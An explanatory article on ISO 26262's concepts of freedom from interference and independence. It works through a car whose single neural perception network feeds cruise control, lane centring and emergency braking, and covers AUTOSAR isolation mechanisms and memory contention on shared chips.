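# Freedom from interference in ISO 26262 and the isolation of learned perception from independent automotive safety monitors

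## What are ISO 26262, learned perception and safety monitors?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on those systems working correctly or failing without hurting anyone. Carmakers and their suppliers use the standard to work out how much rigour each part of a braking, steering or driver-assistance system needs, and to collect evidence that they applied it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the current, second edition in 2018.

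Many of these systems now depend on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A single network often processes images from the forward camera for several functions at once. Because networks make mistakes, engineers may add a safety monitor, a separate part that checks the result and can intervene. How well this arrangement contains an error depends partly on what the standard's terms require and partly on how real systems behave when someone tries to deceive them.

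### What the standard covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards caused by malfunctions of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, including interactions between those systems. One such hazard is a car accelerating because a control unit misread the pedal. The standard excludes electric shock, fire, smoke and radiation unless such a malfunction directly causes them. The 2011 edition covered only passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition also covers trucks, buses, trailers and motorcycles, but not mopeds.

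ISO 26262 covers systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or code that are present in every copy of the product. It also covers random hardware failures, such as a memory cell wearing out. Software does not wear out, so its own failures are all systematic.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the third edition of ISO 26262, excludes nominal performance from its scope, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has gone wrong. This exclusion matters for neural networks, which can misjudge a scene without any fault. A twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 14 October 2026. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the safety-testing company UL, forecast publication in 2027 and listed artificial intelligence among the topics for revision.

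### How it differs from a law

ISO 26262 is a voluntary industry standard in the United States, as Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) note in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the federal road-safety regulator. It is not formally required in Europe either. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, points out that the standard is neither an EU nor a UN regulation, so a carmaker can get a vehicle type approved without it.

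In practice, few companies feel free to ignore ISO 26262. According to ZVEI, a carmaker must pay for damage under German product liability law unless it can prove that it developed the product by state-of-the-art methods, and the industry usually treats full compliance with the standard as the minimum for that proof. Most contracts with electronics suppliers also require compliance. ZVEI acknowledges that, strictly, only a judge could decide whether the standard was necessary in a given case, but advises companies to assume that it was.

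Binding rules have moved closer to what ISO 26262 covers. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* governs systems that give a driver sustained help with both speed and steering. To get approval, a manufacturer must submit a safety concept that describes how the system stays safe with and without faults, but it may choose its own method of analysis. The approval authority then simulates the failure of at least one unit. The regulation excludes several simultaneous failures from these checks and leaves them to the manufacturer's own analysis.

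China has gone further. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements and testing methods for advanced emergency braking system* (2025), which takes effect on 1 January 2028, contains a mandatory annex on functional safety and incorporates GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262, by reference. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), an article from the Chinese motor trade press, reports that two newer mandatory standards, for combined driver assistance and for automated driving, follow the same pattern. Under these standards, market approval requires a check of functional-safety documents as well as track and road tests. A chip-safety specialist quoted in the article explains that a test drive cannot reproduce most of the faults that can occur inside a chip, so passing one proves little about how the car would behave if those faults occurred.

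ISO 26262 does not require a certificate, though some testing firms sell them. For the stricter levels, an assessor examines the safety case, the documented argument that the product is acceptably safe, and recommends whether to accept the product. The level determines how independent the assessor must be of the development team. ZVEI reports that the industry has no qualification scheme for assessors and relies on their experience and reputation. Calling perception software "non-certified" therefore means only that nobody has developed and assessed it to the integrity level of the functions that use it, and it may still be very good software.

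### From a hazard to a requirement

The standard's method starts with the whole vehicle and works inwards. Engineers first take a function, such as lane centring, and ask what could happen on the road if it malfunctioned, regardless of how it was built. They then rate the risk of each hazardous event, which is a hazard combined with a driving situation. In an example from the consultancy Kugler Maag, headlights going out unintentionally are a hazard, and the same failure at night on a winding country road is a hazardous event.

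Engineers derive a safety goal, which is a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle, from each hazard that matters. They break the goal down into more detailed safety requirements and assign each of these to an element. In ISO 26262 an element is a system or any part of one, in hardware or software, so a camera, a braking controller and a neural network can be elements. Each requirement inherits the integrity level of its goal, and the element must meet the requirement at that level.

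Becker and colleagues followed this chain for a generic lane-centring system. One of their five hazards is that the system corrects the steering too little and the car leaves its lane or the road. The corresponding safety goal is essentially to prevent this. From five goals, they derived 47 functional safety requirements for the control module, the lane-detection sensors, the power supply, the communication links and other parts. They also added 26 safety requirements of their own. Through these steps, a requirement about the car's position on the road leads to a requirement on the output of a particular sensor.

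### Severity, exposure and controllability

The automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, expresses how strict a requirement is. It runs from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. Engineers obtain it by rating each hazardous event on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
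| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in the driving situation, regardless of how often the part fails. A lookup table converts the three ratings into a level. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table. When every class is 1 or higher, adding the three class numbers gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower sum is QM (quality management), which means that no ASIL applies and ordinary quality processes are enough.

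A steering malfunction at motorway speed could kill (S3), the driving situation occurs on most drives (E4), and the driver could hardly correct the malfunction in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. An event with severe but probably survivable injuries (S2), in a situation of low probability (E2), that a driver can normally control (C2) adds up to 6, which gives QM.

The second result, QM, is easy to misread because a hazard rated QM can still cause serious injury. For example, Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed the unintended activation of a hands-off driving feature and rated it S2 and C2, with a result of QM. The table gives QM for S2 and C2 only if exposure is E2 or lower.

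ISO defines controllability, the third scale, by the timely reactions of the people involved, who can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that the car's own electronics do not count. Even a capable monitor therefore cannot lower the rating of the original hazard. It is used later, as a means of meeting the requirement.

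Assumptions about the driver can also change the ASIL rating substantially. Becker and colleagues rated their lane-centring hazards between ASIL B and ASIL D for systems that keep the driver engaged, and rated all of them D where the driver might stop paying attention. The Qualcomm rating is based on the driver remaining responsible for the vehicle. This reasonably describes who is legally in charge, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what someone with their hands off the wheel will do in the next two seconds.

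### Cameras, monitors and patches

Learned perception is software, usually a neural network trained on data, that turns sensor signals into a description of the road scene. A camera supplies only a grid of brightness and colour values. Early layers of the network respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into vehicles and lane markings. Distance can be estimated from geometry. If a camera has a focal length of *f* pixels and a car of real width *W* appears *w* pixels wide, the car is about *fW/w* away. With *f* = 1,000, *W* = 1.8 metres and *w* = 60, the distance is 30 metres. Some systems calculate this explicitly. In others, the network learns the relation, along with other cues, from images paired with distances measured by radar or a laser scanner. To find the lane path, the network marks the lane lines or predicts points along the lane directly, and other software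 fits a curve through them. The steering controller compares the car's position and heading with that curve and commands a correction.

A safety monitor is a separate element that checks another element, or the driving situation, and can limit, override or stop the vehicle's action. The simplest kind is a range check, which might reject any steering command above a fixed limit. A plausibility check, as ZVEI describes it, compares a value with another source or with earlier values from the same source. For example, a car 30 metres ahead cannot be 80 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. When the monitor finds a problem, the vehicle needs a safe response. The options in UN Regulation No 171 are to continue with part of the system, switch to a backup, or remove the function. Engineers like monitors because they can be far simpler than the network they check, which makes them far easier to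 develop to a high ASIL. But simple monitors can miss errors. A range check will accept a wrong distance of 45 metres, because 45 metres is an ordinary distance.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern on an object or surface, designed to make a perception network err. A passer-by might take it for a sticker or a poster, but it may cause the network to miss an object, misjudge its distance or trace a lane that does not exist. An attacker does not have to break into the car's computers, and no component fails in the usual sense. Glare and heavy rain also cause perception errors, but a patch is deliberate, so error rates from ordinary driving are a poor guide to the errors it can cause. Researchers can also use patches to produce a perception error and observe how far it spreads through the vehicle.

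### One network, three functions

A simple car, the example car from here on, is enough to show the problem. It has one forward camera and one non-certified neural network with two outputs: the distance to the vehicle in front (the lead vehicle) and the path of the lane. Three functions consume them:

- Adaptive cruise control uses the lead-vehicle distance to keep a gap, and the lane path to pick out which vehicle is the lead one.
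- Lane centring uses the lane path to steer.
- Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses the lead-vehicle distance to judge whether a crash is imminent, and the lane path to judge whether the obstacle is actually in the way.

The set-up is realistic. Abbaspour and colleagues describe perception software that feeds cruise control, lane keeping and emergency braking together, and report that its early stages often rely on QM components. ZVEI's guideline, however, states that QM software "must not be used to realize safety-related functionalities". The carmaker also cannot leave out emergency braking, the most safety-critical of the three functions. The EU has required it in new cars since July 2024, according to newmobility.news' *China mandates automatic emergency braking, four years after Europe* (2026), and China's requirement begins in 2028.

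Engineers have good reasons to share the network. A second camera and processor would add to the price of every car. The early layers account for much of the computation, so running them three times on the same image would use more processor time and electricity for little gain. Sharing also keeps the functions consistent. If cruise control and emergency braking estimated the lead vehicle's position separately, one might accelerate while the other braked.

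This consistency also means that the functions share the network's errors. Suppose the lead vehicle is 30 metres away and the network reports 45. Cruise control lets the gap shrink, and emergency braking, which should catch that mistake, uses the same 45 metres and may brake too late. The carmaker has two safety problems here. The first is to keep such an error from spreading harmfully from the network to the functions that use it, which is roughly what the standard means by freedom from interference. The second is to prevent one cause from defeating a function and its safeguard together, which the stricter property of independence requires. A monitor helps with the second problem only if it has some way to determine that the true distance is 30 metres.

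## What does freedom from interference require, and how does it differ from independence?

ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference and independence by the failures they rule out. To apply either term to the example car, an engineer has to know the kind of failure and the elements involved.

### Failures that spread and failures with a shared cause

In a cascading failure, the failure of one element causes another element to fail. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly causes two or more elements to fail, without one failure causing another. A common mode failure is a common cause failure in which the elements fail in the same way.

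ISO illustrates common mode failure with two temperature sensors. The system compares their readings and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If one event causes similar errors in both sensors, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system detects no fault. How similar the failures must be to go undetected depends on the comparison. When two processors run the same program and hardware compares their outputs at every cycle, an error goes undetected only if both processors fail in exactly the same way.

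Dependent failures are either cascading or common cause failures. According to exida, a functional-safety certification and training company, the 2011 edition defined failures A and B as dependent if the probability of both occurring does not equal the product of their separate probabilities, that is, if P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B).

Redundant designs rely on that multiplication. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, gives an illustrative example. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, laser scanner and radar) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively, so their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two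 sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 0.000011. If the misses instead overlap as much as possible, so that whenever a better sensor misses a pedestrian the worse ones do too, the chance is 2/1,002, or about 0.002. That is roughly 180 times higher, although each sensor's miss probability is unchanged.

Two elements have freedom from interference if no cascading failure between them could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. They have independence if no dependent failure, whether cascading or common cause, could lead to such a violation. A failure can therefore spread from one element to the other without breaking either property, as long as it could not lead to the violation of a safety requirement.

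In *Independence and Non-interference*, published two years before the first edition of ISO 26262, Leeman, Degoul and Chaussis (2009) explained that coexisting elements of different criticality need freedom from interference, while a function and the safety mechanism that guards it need independence.

### Four cases on the example car

Suppose the example car also has a monitor and a dashboard display. The monitor checks the network's distance estimate and warns the driver if something is wrong, and the display draws the surrounding traffic. The table classifies four events, and its last two columns show whether each property still holds when the event occurs.

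| Event | Elements | Kind of failure | Freedom from interference | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bug makes the network's software overwrite memory that AEB uses, and AEB stops working | Network and AEB | Cascading | No | No |
| The network's software crashes, and the traffic display goes blank | Network and display | Cascading, without violating a safety requirement | Yes | Yes |
| A shared power supply fails, and the network and the monitor shut down | Network and monitor | Common cause | Yes | No |
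| A wrong calibration value makes the network and the monitor both calculate 45 metres instead of 30 | Network and monitor | Common mode | Yes | No |

The power failure is the simplest example of how two elements can have freedom from interference and still lack independence. Neither the network nor the monitor caused the other to fail, so stronger isolation between them would not have helped. The car still lost both its distance measurement and the element that should have warned the driver about the loss.

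The calibration error is harder to notice because everything keeps running. Suppose the network and the monitor both calculate distance with the formula *fW/w* from the previous section, and both read the camera's focal length *f* from the same file. If the file contains 1,500 pixels instead of the correct 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide that appears 60 pixels wide seems to be 1,500 × 1.8 / 60 = 45 metres away instead of 30. The monitor detects no error because its result matches the network's.

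### What changed in 2018

The 2011 edition defined a cascading failure as an element's failure that causes other elements of the same item to fail. An item is the system or combination of systems that provides a vehicle function, such as braking or steering. In the 2018 edition, ISO widened the definition so that the root cause may lie inside or outside the element that fails first, and the failure may spread to a different item.

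The addition about the root cause means that a failure can count as cascading even if it began outside the first element to fail. Suppose water gets into the camera's connector, the network's software crashes on the garbled images, and AEB then hangs while it waits for a distance. Under the 2018 wording this is clearly a cascading failure, because the network's failure caused AEB's, even though the water caused the network's. The new wording does not settle whether a network that runs perfectly but misjudges a scene has failed at all.

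The addition about other items matters because a carmaker may well treat adaptive cruise control, lane centring and AEB as three items. The 2011 definition would then not have covered a failure that spread from lane centring to AEB. Item boundaries have also become harder to draw. In the presentation *Developments in ISO 26262*, Ward (2025), head of functional safety at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, says the standard developed around separate systems such as braking and steering. Newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. Ward lists scoping the safety work and demonstrating freedom from interference among the resulting challenges.

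The note beside the definition also changed, from distinguishing cascading failures from common cause failures in 2011 to adding in 2018 that a cascading failure can be one of the root causes of a common cause failure. For example, suppose a software bug makes the network output 45 metres instead of 30, so that cruise control closes the gap and AEB brakes too late. This is a cascading failure from the network to AEB, but it is also a common cause failure of cruise control and AEB, because both received the same wrong number and neither disturbed the other. Cruise control and AEB could therefore fail together even without interfering with each other, so a claim of freedom from interference means little unless it names the elements it covers.

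The wording may change again. The comment periods for ISO's second working draft of the new vocabulary and for Part 9, which covers dependent failures, closed on 3 March 2026.

### Can an element disturb another without failing?

All of these definitions depend on the meaning of "failure". In the 2011 edition, an element fails when it can no longer perform a function as required. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that this leaves a gap, because without some protection mechanism an element can perform its own function flawlessly and still make another element fail.

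Suppose the example car's network always delivers correct distances but uses so much processor time that AEB runs late. Read literally, the 2011 definition of a cascading failure does not cover this case, because the network never failed. The two elements would then have freedom from interference even though the network takes processor time that AEB needs, which is surely not the intended result.

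Rae (2017) thought the problem would disappear if engineers took failure to mean that an element cannot meet its requirements, including its safety requirements. In Rae's view, refusing to repair a disruptive component because it had not technically failed would be a more serious problem than the standard's wording. This reading is sensible, but it works only if someone has written the relevant requirement. For example, if the network uses too much processor time, that counts as a failure only if its requirements limit that time.

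Thomas (2017) agreed that this happens and named three ways: an element can take too many processor cycles, hold on to a shared resource, or use storage that another element is using. He did not think better definitions would solve the practical problem. Engineers generally cannot assess everything that every element might do. They have to show that elements at a lower level of assurance cannot disrupt the critical ones, which usually requires architectural protection, such as separate processors or a highly trustworthy scheduler.

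Those drafting the second edition knew of the gap. Ward (2017) told the list about proposals for more guidance on "dependent failure initiators", the failure modes that could destroy freedom from interference or independence. He believed the guidance was meant to cover an element that operates normally but still disturbs another, for example through a timing conflict.

The engineers also disagreed about how far to trust a claim of non-interference. Pont (2017) was sceptical of claims that one software component could not interfere with another on the same processor. He was sometimes less sceptical of the weaker claim that the system would detect interference. Chapman (2017), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 55, Issue 12*, answered a similar doubt from experience. His project had claimed that less critical modules could not interfere with modules at SIL 4 (the strictest level in IEC 61508, the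 general standard from which ISO 26262 descends), and the system went into service. This example does not show that the same argument would work for a large neural network on a modern chip, and Chapman allowed that his definition of "interfere" might differ from his critic's.

### The coexistence rule

Part 9 of the standard confusingly uses the word "interference" in a narrower sense. In the 2011 text, as quoted by exida, interference is a cascading failure that spreads from a sub-element with a lower ASIL or none to one with a higher ASIL, and violates a safety requirement. The definition of "freedom from interference" does not mention ASILs. Suppose cruise control and AEB both carry ASIL B, and a fault in cruise control disables AEB. This is not "interference" in the Part 9 sense, because the levels are equal, but the two functions still lack freedom from interference.

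Engineers do not always distinguish these meanings. ZVEI's guideline states that freedom from interference does not require preventing failures from spreading between elements of the same ASIL, which is true of the upward sense but not of the defined term. Readers of a safety case should therefore check which meaning it uses, particularly where functions at the same ASIL depend on one another.

The upward sense is the basis of the coexistence rule, which determines whether software of different integrity levels may run together. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises basic vehicle software, describes the rule in its *Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR*. If software components have different ASIL ratings, the developer must either develop all of the software to the highest ASIL present or ensure that lower-rated components cannot interfere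 with higher-rated ones.

ZVEI calls these options "Maximum ASIL Design" and "Mixed ASIL Design" and compares their advantages and drawbacks. Developing everything to the highest level avoids the extra complexity and processor time of partitions, and it raises the quality of the parts that are not safety-related. But it takes more effort and makes outside software hard to use, because the buyer often does not know how the supplier developed it. Software with a high ASIL can also still contain errors, and without partitions nothing in the design stops them from spreading.

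A mixed design allows the carmaker to keep existing QM software and apply the strict methods only to the parts that need them. The mechanism that keeps the parts separate must meet the highest ASIL on the computer. It may either prevent interference or detect it and limit its effects in time. ZVEI considers detection sufficient if the software can still reach and hold a safe state after the function has degraded. Separation is hard to add to older software, where safety-related and other functions are often tightly coupled.

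The rule covers software that shares a computer with a safety function, but it does not allow the safety function to rely on that software's output. An infotainment program rated QM may run beside AEB if it cannot disturb AEB. The example car's network supplies the distance AEB acts on, so even perfect separation of their memory and processor time would not show that AEB can rely on that distance.

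### Dependent failure analysis

Engineers carry out a dependent failure analysis to support a claim of freedom from interference or independence. The requirements for this analysis are in clause 7 of Part 9. The 2018 edition contains more guidance than the previous one, including an annex with a framework for identifying dependent failures.

The analysis starts from a pair or group of elements and the property they must have, which is independence for the example car's network and monitor. The engineers list what the two share or exchange, such as a power supply, a clock, memory, a camera, calibration data or a software library. For each entry, they ask whether a failure could pass from one element to the other or one cause could make both fail, and whether the result could violate a safety requirement. If so, they remove the shared part or add a measure. A second power supply would deal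 with the power failure in the table above, and separately stored calibration values would deal with a corrupted file. Separate storage would not help if the same person had typed the same wrong number into both files.

Engineers use a related analysis of the software architecture to find which failures need safety measures. ZVEI gives the example of a steering-column lock that must never engage while the car is moving. The analyst applies guide words from the standard, such as "too high", "too late" and "stuck-at", to each signal to identify what could go wrong. If the speed signal is above zero while the car is parked, the lock stays open, which is a nuisance but safe. If the signal is zero while the car is moving, the steering can lock, so this failure needs a safety measure.

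ZVEI advises against weighing software failures by probability, because software does not wear out. A software fault either violates a requirement or does not. If an element's failure would violate a requirement, the developer must implement a measure against that failure.

No supplier of basic software can complete dependent failure analysis in advance, because whether two elements share a dangerous cause of failure depends on the particular car. AUTOSAR lists this analysis among the measures it does not deliver, along with the overall safety concept and the safety case. It also warns that developers can build unsafe systems with its safety mechanisms.

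### Memory, timing and messages

For software, Annex D of Part 6 gives examples of faults that cause interference. The table gives AUTOSAR's summary of these faults and the AUTOSAR mechanisms that address each group. In a deadlock, programs wait for each other forever, while in a livelock they keep reacting to each other without making progress. The stack is the memory a program uses for temporary data.

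| Fault group | Examples | AUTOSAR mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Corrupted content, access to another element's memory, inconsistent data, stack overflow or underflow | Memory partitions |
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution, deadlock, livelock, wrong allocation of processor time, wrong synchronisation | Execution budgets, watchdog supervision |
| Exchange of information | Repeated, lost, delayed, inserted, misaddressed, reordered or corrupted messages, different information for different receivers, a blocked channel | End-to-end protection |

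#### Memory partitions

A memory partition is a region of memory that only certain software may change. The operating system stores the permissions in a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks each access. If the network's software tries to write into AEB's partition, the circuit blocks the attempt and alerts the operating system, which responds as the developer configured it. This would have stopped the memory overwrite in the first row of the example-car table.

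AUTOSAR describes several limits of memory partitioning. Components in the same partition can still corrupt each other, so developers should not put components with different ASILs in the same partition. Software that runs in the processor's privileged mode is not restricted, and in a typical set-up this includes all basic software, such as drivers and communication services. In some chips, the protection unit sits inside one processor core and checks only that core, so other cores, and devices that read and write memory directly, bypass it. This matters for perception because neural-network accelerators usually fetch images and network data directly from memory.

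Software can also detect corrupted data without a memory protection unit, for example by storing each safety-related value twice, once normally and once with every bit inverted, and comparing the copies before using the value. ZVEI considers such methods sufficient for typical ASIL A and B projects, but considers a memory protection unit typically necessary for ASIL C and D.

#### Execution budgets and watchdogs

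Suppose AEB needs 5 milliseconds of processor time in every 20. A higher-priority task that prepares images for the network normally takes 10 milliseconds, so AEB finishes after 15 milliseconds. If the image task instead takes 18 milliseconds, AEB finishes after 23 milliseconds and misses its deadline.

A deadline check would flag AEB, even though the image task caused the delay, so the AUTOSAR operating system limits the causes of lateness instead. It gives each task an execution budget, a maximum time for which it may block shared resources, and a minimum interval between activations. If the image task had a budget of 12 milliseconds, the operating system would intervene before the task could make AEB miss its deadline, and AEB would finish after 17 milliseconds.

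Watchdog supervision checks whether software makes progress. Developers place checkpoints in a program, and each checkpoint reports to a watchdog manager when execution reaches it. The manager can check that a periodic program runs neither too often nor too rarely, that the time between two checkpoints is acceptable, and that the checkpoints come in a valid order. The manager checks the time between two checkpoints only when the second one reports, so if the program hangs before then, this check raises no alarm and another check must detect the hang.

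When supervision fails, the manager can trigger recovery in the program or reset the whole microcontroller. A reset clears many faults but interrupts every other function on that microcontroller. The engineers must therefore decide whether losing AEB during a restart is acceptable.

#### End-to-end protection

End-to-end protection adds control data to a message at the sender and checks it at the receiver. The software and wiring in between may then be of lower integrity, because the receiver can detect most of the errors they introduce. In AUTOSAR's Profile 1, the control data consist of a 4-bit counter and an 8-bit checksum. The sender and receiver are also both configured with a data ID, a number specific to the message. The sender uses the ID to calculate the checksum but does not transmit the ID.

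The real checksum is a cyclic redundancy check, the remainder from a special kind of division. This example uses simple addition, which is weaker but shows the principle. Suppose the distance message has data ID 100, and the network outputs 30 metres with the counter at 7. The checksum is 30 + 7 + 100 = 137, so the sender transmits 30, 7 and 137. The receiver adds its own copy of the ID to 30 and 7, also gets 137, and accepts the message. The table shows what happens to this message and to possible later ones.

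| What happens | Distance | Counter | Checksum received | Checksum calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct message | 30 | 7 | 137 | 137 | Accept |
| A bit flips on the way and turns 30 into 62 | 62 | 7 | 137 | 169 | Reject: corrupted |
| The same message arrives again | 30 | 7 | 137 | 137 | Reject: counter has not advanced |
| A message with data ID 101 arrives by mistake | 30 | 8 | 139 | 138 | Reject: wrong sender or address |
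| The next message never arrives | – | – | – | – | Timeout |
| The network outputs 45 metres instead of 30 | 45 | 8 | 153 | 153 | Accept |

The last message passes every check because no fault occurred during transmission. The sender calculated a correct checksum for a wrong distance, so a stronger checksum would make no difference. Profile 4, which AUTOSAR designed for long messages, has a 32-bit checksum, a 16-bit counter and a 32-bit ID, and it would still deliver the wrong distance of 45 metres.

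ZVEI's steering-lock example reflects this limit. Its safety measure accepts a speed of zero only if the end-to-end check passes, but it also requires the speed signal to meet ASIL D where it enters the software, because the value still has to be correct before it goes into the message. A plausibility check can help if the wrong value looks wrong, but ZVEI warns that the chance of detection depends strongly on which faults the designer assumed. For example, a distance reading that drifts slowly from 30 to 45 metres might never make an implausible jump.

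The protection has weaknesses even against the faults it targets. A 16-bit ID has 65,536 values and an 8-bit checksum only 256, so different IDs can produce the same checksum, and a misdirected message can then pass as genuine. AUTOSAR also points out that the control data contain no time stamp, so the check does not guarantee fresh information. If the perception network needs 200 milliseconds to process an image and the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 20 metres per second, the distance is already 4 metres too long when it goes into the message, even though the counter and checksum are correct.

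### Why partitions are not enough on shared chips

The mechanisms above work best on a simple microcontroller. Perception needs far more computing power and usually runs on a larger chip, where several processor cores share memory with a graphics processor or another accelerator. The cores may also share caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Many designers divide such a chip with a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems in separate virtual machines.

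The doctoral thesis *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) distinguishes spatial isolation, which gives each program its own memory and devices, from temporal isolation, which prevents one program from making another malfunction by holding a shared resource for too long. Partitions on one chip still share caches, internal connections and memory, so they can affect each other's timing even when neither can access the other's data.

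A carefully planned processor schedule does not break this link. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) considers a car computer that runs chassis control every 10 milliseconds alongside bursts of camera processing and an infotainment system. It recommends a scheduler that reserves processor time for chassis control and gives the rest to the others. But this guarantees only processor time. Chassis control may have a core to itself at the right moment and still have to wait for data, and limiting that wait takes additional hardware mechanisms.

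Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *H-MBR*, measured how long the wait can be. They ran automotive benchmark programs on one core of a four-core chip while a second virtual machine wrote continuously to memory from the other three. Although the hypervisor kept the two machines' memory separate, one memory-intensive image-processing benchmark took up to 2.3 times as long as it did alone. The second machine was designed to cause as much contention as possible, so the result doesn't predict the slowdown under ordinary workloads. A stress test like this is still more useful for a safety argument than a forecast of ordinary slowdowns, because AEB must meet its deadline even in the worst case.

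Such contention can also cause the timing protection to act against the wrong program. If AEB normally needs 5 milliseconds and memory delays stretch this to 11.5, AEB may exceed its execution budget. The operating system would then act against AEB, even though a program on another core caused the delay while staying within its own budget. Execution budgets limit how long a program may use a processor, but not how much memory traffic it may generate in that time.

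The contention is no smaller where accelerators are involved. *Ripple* (2026) measured it on the GB10, a chip for desktop AI computers on which the processor and the graphics unit share memory. The processor could read about 150 gigabytes per second when the graphics unit's data fitted into that unit's own cache, but only about 85 when the data spilled into main memory. In a separate test, the average delay per memory access rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI models on robots and similar machines, reports that memory contention alone can slow some robot-control networks from about 30 frames per second to between 6 and 12 under a realistic sensor load. If the example car's network slowed that much, the time between distance updates would grow from 33 milliseconds to between 83 and 167.

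These results come from robots and desktop hardware, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the workload. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) ran several neural networks at once on one graphics processor and found no interference between copies of ResNet18, an image-recognition network so small that it left much of the hardware unused. A carmaker therefore has to measure interference on its own chip and software, and may have to do so again if an update makes the network larger.

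Hardware designers offer several remedies, and each has complications. One is to reserve part of a shared cache for each program. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) tested this on three chips and found that it helped less on NVIDIA's Orin, a chip family for cars and robots, than on a simpler chip. Some ways of dividing Orin's cache made the test program slower than no division. Placing programs in different clusters of Orin's cores helped more, because they disturbed each other far less than programs in the same cluster.

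Another remedy, the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), deals with the accelerators that bypass a core's memory protection unit. It checks and translates the memory addresses they use, which keeps each device within its own region. But the devices share the IOMMU's small cache of recent translations, and when one device fills it, another has to wait while the IOMMU looks up its addresses again. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, found that this could make small data transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. They call the delay moderate and leave its effect on whole systems to later work, but it means that a component that provides spatial isolation can weaken temporal isolation. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) compared similar checking circuits for another processor family and also found that their design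 affects how predictable memory access times are.

The most direct remedy is to limit memory traffic. Oliveira and colleagues gave the non-critical virtual machine a budget of memory accesses for each short period. A hardware counter tracks the accesses, and when a core has used up its share, the hypervisor idles it until the next period. Strict budgets eliminated the critical program's slowdown. The bookkeeping reduced the non-critical machine's performance by 14.3% with one-microsecond periods, but by less than 1% with ten-microsecond periods.

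A memory budget works well when the heavy memory user is an infotainment system, because a slow-loading map doesn't endanger anyone. In the example car, the heavy user is likely to be the perception network, and AEB needs its output. A budget strict enough to protect AEB's own calculation could delay the distance estimate that the calculation uses.

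## What must be shown when one perception component serves several safety functions?

A memory partition can stop the example car's network from overwriting AEB's data, and an execution budget can stop it from delaying AEB. Neither ensures that the network reports the correct distance. AEB uses that distance to decide whether to brake, so the carmaker also has to show that the distance is accurate enough, or that the car stays safe when it is not.

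### Running beside a function or supplying it

Under the coexistence rule, partitioning is enough for software that shares a computer with AEB but that AEB does not need, such as a music player. AEB cannot work without the network, which supplies the distance AEB acts on. Some of AEB's safety requirements therefore apply to the network's output, and partitioning cannot meet them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers the coexistence of elements in one clause and the splitting of safety requirements between elements in another, but the two are easy to confuse. If a safety case truthfully states that the perception software does not interfere with AEB, a reader may conclude that AEB can rely on the software. ZVEI compares software of mixed integrity to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Partitioning removes a component from that chain only if the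 safety function does not use the component's output.

### The strictest requirement sets the level

An element gets its ASIL from the requirements that engineers allocate to it. Mohan (2018) explains in the thesis *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* that engineers develop the element with the rigour this level demands. If several functions place requirements on one element, the strictest of their ASILs applies to the whole element.

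The table shows this for the example car. The requirements and ASILs are illustrative assumptions, and a real hazard analysis would produce more requirements for each function.

| Function | Assumed requirement on the network | Assumed ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Do not report the lead vehicle much farther away than it is | B |
| AEB | Do not report an obstacle close ahead when the road is clear | C |
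| Lane centring | Do not report a path that leads out of the lane | D |

On these assumptions, the network must meet ASIL D, including for its distance output, although no function in the table requires more than ASIL C for distance. The carmaker could treat the final layers that calculate distance as a separate ASIL C element if it showed that they cannot interfere with the lane path. The early layers would still need ASIL D because they serve both outputs.

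The required ASIL depends on what the car does with the network's output, so it can change while the network stays the same. If the carmaker first sold the car with cruise control alone, the network would need ASIL B. If a later update added lane centring using the same network, the requirement would rise to ASIL D.

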